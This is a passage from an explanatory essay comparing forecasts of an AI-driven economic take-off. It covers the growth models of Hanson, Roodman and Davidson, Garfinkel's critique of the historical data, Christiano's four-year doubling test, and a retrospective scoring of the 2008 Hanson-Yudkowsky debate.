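One way to check the method is to test it on the shift to industry, using only earlier data. A forecaster in 1700 who knew only the 250-fold speed-up from hunting to farming would have predicted a new doubling time of 909 ÷ 250, or 3.6 years. That is within a factor of two of Hanson's 6.3 years and about a factor of four of the 15 years we observe, which is reasonably close for a forecast based on one past case. But the forecaster would have had to assume that a new mode was coming.

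The precision is much less convincing, because nearly all of it comes from adding the brains, a case that isn't an economy. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, the farming and industrial transitions alone give a 95 per cent range from no speed-up to a doubling time of less than an hour and a half. Including the brains narrows the range to doubling times between half a week and seven weeks.

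The result also depends on how many transitions one counts. Hanson fitted a second model that added the modes together, and it required an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. The speed-ups were then less alike, and the estimates for the next doubling time were 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent.

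Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The model with the extra mode predicted that world product would rise 35-fold by 2000, and it rose 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only a 22-fold rise because it put the middle of the industrial transition around 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, so he concluded that the method was better at forecasting growth rates than dates.

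The forecast dates range from 1976 to 2120. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date would be 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson returned to the forecast in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He gave speed-ups of 250 times for farming and 60 times for industry, and expected the next doubling time to be between a week and a month. Dividing the 15-year doubling time he quotes there by these speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper.

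Hanson was also less certain than some readers may have thought. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He complained on Overcoming Bias that the magazine had made the article's opening too bold. His last draft said a transition like farming or industry "may" come, but the printed version said he expected a more dramatic one.

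A leap in AI ability wouldn't change this forecast by itself. Hanson points out that some part of the economy often grows much faster than the whole, and that such parts almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the whole. AI companies' revenues have been growing several-fold a year, but they belong in this class until they noticeably raise total growth. If they did, a forecaster would have to change the model by adding another mode to the curve.

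Hanson had a causal reason to expect that mode to come from AI. Each ordinary industry is a small share of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one has a limited effect. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect the whole economy at once.

### Roodman's accelerating economy

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the same history as one process that speeds up as it grows. In the standard view, world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treated this as an inside view and used data from 10,000 BC to 2019 to construct an outside view. In simplified form, his equation is

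growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product. The first term represents reinvestment, since a richer world can put more into tools, skills and new ideas. B is the scale effect, which controls how much faster a larger economy grows. The constant δ covers steady losses, such as machines wearing out, or steady gains. The full version is

dY = (s × Y¹⁺ᴮ + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

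where dt is a tiny step in time, dW is a random step, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A plague or an early invention of the wheel therefore changes everything that comes later. Roodman chose this form for the shocks partly because it let him calculate exact probabilities, and he warned that it might misjudge how random history has been.

If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, growth accelerates and output can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the size of the economy makes the reinvestment part of its growth about 1.5 times as fast. The median date for infinite output, projected from 2019, was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The equation gave a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never explode, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness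 would make an explosion merely possible.

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail somewhere. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman tests whether it failed during the industrial revolution. He fitted the equation to data up to 1700, simulated many possible paths from 1700 to 1820, and found that the real figure for 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for other dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only the data available before that date.

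The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for 1870 already included the fast growth up to 1820. If the equation were right, the 14 results would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and the chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile would be only about 1 in 90. A single value at the 95th percentile might have been an outlier, but three high values in a row look much more like a structural break. Roodman concluded that growth in the 19th century broke with the past.

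The four values since 1990 were all low, which is a serious problem for the 2047 date. Without shocks or depreciation, if B is 0.55, each doubling of output takes about 32 per cent of the time left before output becomes infinite. Since 2019 was 28 years before 2047, output would have to double in the next nine years, or grow by about 8 per cent a year. It grew by an average of 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019.

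Roodman still thinks the acceleration deserves attention because ordinary economic theory can explain it. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. A generation later it has two units of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If the economy then adds 4 units to each input, it has 6 of each, three times as many, and output rises ninefold to 36. Economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it.

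He doesn't take the infinity literally. The time new ideas take to spread is enough to keep output finite. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

Extending such curves has failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and then halved. A reader of *Modeling the human trajectory* pointed out that the population model stopped working when higher incomes no longer led people to have more children, and thought it natural that models of early growth eventually fail.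 The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show when a model of output will fail or whether output will then be higher or lower than predicted.

A leap in AI ability enters Roodman's equation only once it raises output. If a shock suddenly doubled output in 2019, the projected time until output becomes infinite would fall from 28 years to about 19. An AI system that could do far more research than its share of output implies would violate the equation's assumption that output alone determines growth, and forecasters would need a different model.

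### Garfinkel's doubts about the early data

Roodman's estimate of B depends on growth having accelerated over thousands of years. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned this in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He argued that the early figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that most of the evidence for it comes from the industrial revolution, which may have been a single event.

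Historians have good population data for very few ancient societies, and they often fill the gaps with their own ideas about how populations grow. A forecaster who fits a curve to their figures may partly be recovering those ideas. A participant in the discussion noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration before 1500. The effect is easy to check with commonly used estimates of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500:

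| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time before the year 1 | Doubling time from the year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

With the first figure, growth sped up by more than half. With the second, it slowed down.

Even perfect population figures might be hard to interpret, because averaging over millennia hides the separate bursts of fast growth that archaeological evidence often shows long before the year 1. Of the alternatives to a single accelerating process, Garfinkel thought the most likely was that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough maximum rate, and that a new era began when that maximum rose.

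Roodman replied that anyone proposing a rival curve should also explain how the errors arise. If a forecaster only adds an error term, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. But he also thought the data so bad that his mathematics might be no more enlightening than an informal argument. His standard error of 0.05 for B is therefore not very reassuring, since it measures how precisely the equation fits the series and has little to do with whether the ancient numbers are right.

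People who see a continuous acceleration point out that incomes in parts of Europe had been rising for centuries before the industrial revolution, and that nobody has found a single cause for it. Others reply that urbanisation, smaller families and changes in government happened at the same time, which looks more like a new kind of economy. It is hard to settle this from the world total, because industry spread from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe and later to Japan, so several fairly sudden national changes could add up to one slow global change.

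If Garfinkel is right, forecasters can no longer cite a steady acceleration as a reason to expect an explosion around the middle of this century. That doesn't rule out another acceleration. As Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes, forecasters are left with Hanson's question of whether there could be another, still faster growth mode, and they have at most two past transitions to go on. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or on the recent stagnation, which seems a fair description of the evidence.

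### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018, Christiano made his expectation of a gradual take-off testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, so the world would already look very different when the fastest growth began. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts, because otherwise a four-year period that included the one-year doubling would automatically count.

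Roodman's curve easily passes Christiano's test. With a B of 0.55 and no shocks, the four-year doubling would end about five years before the one-year doubling began. Hanson's forecast for the whole economy would narrowly fail, although he is the best-known critic of a sudden take-off by a single AI project. In his 2008 article, he estimates that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. If the growth rate climbed by a constant percentage throughout those three years, output would rise by only about 80 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

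According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano thinks safety researchers roughly agree that progress will be extremely fast once AI reaches human level. They disagree mainly about what happens before then. If AI's ability to improve itself grows gradually, weaker systems will already have sped up research, so human-level AI should arrive sooner than in an otherwise similar world with a sudden take-off. A gradual take-off may therefore not provide the extra time that someone might hope for.

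Christiano's test measures economic output, so a leap in AI ability would make it fail only if the leap skipped the whole stage of 19 per cent growth and businesses adopted the new systems very quickly. Slow adoption could hide a discontinuity in AI ability, and Yudkowsky raised the same objection to measuring AI by its revenue.

### Compute and software feedback

Economic history provides little evidence about how AI itself would improve during a take-off. Davidson modelled this in 2023 using "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. He defined take-off as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was that the second kind of AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

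If effective compute grows at a constant rate,

length of take-off in years = log₁₀(gap) ÷ number of tenfold increases a year

If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and growth is tenfold a year, take-off lasts four years. In the full model, growth speeds up because partly capable AI helps with research and attracts investment. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

Davidson used past cases mostly to estimate the size of the gap. He looked at how abilities vary with brain size in animals and humans, and with training compute in existing AI systems. So the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky used as a direct precedent for a jump, is evidence about one parameter in this model.

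The simple formula makes it easy to see how much depends on the interpretation of a jump:

| What the jump turns out to be | What changes | Length of take-off |
|---|---|---|
| A single tenfold gain in software efficiency during take-off | An input | 3 years |
| Research that stays twice as fast (100-fold growth a year) | A parameter | 2 years |
| A sign that the gap is only 100-fold | A parameter | 2 years |
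| A sign that ability doesn't depend smoothly on effective compute | The model | The formula no longer applies |

By 2025 Davidson was also working on a narrower question, which was whether AI could keep improving its own software without any more chips. The answer depends on a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice as efficient software means twice as much research a year. Then

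next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer and the feedback loop runs down. Here are the first four doublings if the first takes six months:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
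| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

The first doubling is the same in every row, so forecasters can't tell from a sudden improvement from AI research, however dramatic, whether the loop will sustain itself. They need to see how much effort the next improvements take.

Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for r in 2025, with a wide range on both sides of 1. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that this kind of feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. Both estimates are conditional on AI having already automated AI research, so they don't predict when that will happen.

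The main weakness is the assumption that research doubles whenever software efficiency does. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't supply more chips. If doubling software efficiency raised the effective amount of research by only 41 per cent (the square root of 2), r would have to exceed 2 before the loop could sustain itself. Past software progress is also an awkward guide, because the number of researchers and their supply of chips grew together, and it is hard to tell which contributed more.

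The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, drew on METR's time horizons for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In one version of its forecast, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days for the trend since 2023. If the first doubling takes that long, the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years.

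A less extreme calculation shows how much one model can change such forecasts. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and each doubling takes 129 days, so the milestone is expected in 3.5 years. Then a new model has twice the expected horizon. A forecaster who treats this as a one-time gain removes one doubling and expects the milestone in 3.2 years, about four months sooner. One who concludes that horizons now double twice as fast expects it in 1.6 years, almost two years sooner.

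These forecasters also mean different things by take-off, so their dates can't be compared directly. Hanson, Roodman and Christiano forecast economic output. In his 2023 model, Davidson forecasts which tasks AI could do, and in later work he tracks software efficiency. If businesses were slow to use AI, Davidson's take-off could finish before Christiano's began without either forecast being wrong.

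### Scoring the 2008 debate

Nobody can yet score forecasts of take-off, but Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions in their debate. About fifteen years later, a reviewer went through the debate's nearly 700 pages to see who had done better. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who held Hanson's view or to someone who held Yudkowsky's.

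Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people enter millions of facts by hand. He thought it had almost no chance of working, while Hanson found it promising. The reviewer also gave Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting hand-coded AI to arrive before emulations of human brains. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first.

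Hanson predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky whether AI projects would be able to use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky expected designs to be so incompatible that improvements would stay inside the project that made them. Hanson expected developers to settle on similar designs, as they do in most technologies, and to borrow each other's improvements. Most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. This is probably the most relevant result for take-off, because Hanson's case against a single dominant project relied on improvements spreading between projects.

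The reviewer also favoured Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, and he expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware. Hanson gave more weight to cheaper hardware. Since 2012, developers have relied on enormous increases in computing power.

Two other disputes had no clear winner. AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of Go, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that simple designs would generalise widely. The reviewer searched the text for his example and couldn't find it.

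The reviewer thought Hanson had done slightly better overall and attributed this to his preference for tested abstractions. Readers disputed several of the scores. One would have awarded Yudkowsky the point on knowledge sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch instead of reusing what an old one has learned. Others replied that researchers can combine parts of different networks, though some methods work only if the networks began their training together.

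One reader suggested that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without the chips, researchers might have made rapid progress anyway. Another pointed out that using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so Yudkowsky's guess about desktops may look better if it was only about running a mind. The reviewer answered that the small models people can run at home are much weaker than the best ones, and that a human-like mind would also have to learn.

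Readers also disagreed about what Hanson's view implied. One remembered him as expecting intelligence to need a lot of custom engineering for separate skills. If so, the success of large, general neural networks would count against his view. The reviewer thought the same networks supported it because they needed so much computing power and human data.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, but most arise because neither man said beforehand what would count against him. One commenter compared this to astrology, where the skill is in writing things that readers will later interpret as correct. The sample is also tiny. There are five clearer predictions if the sharing of knowledge and the sharing of algorithms are counted separately, and they split three to two in Hanson's favour. If the two men were equally good forecasters and the five questions were independent, Hanson would win at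 least three half the time. None of the five tested whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.
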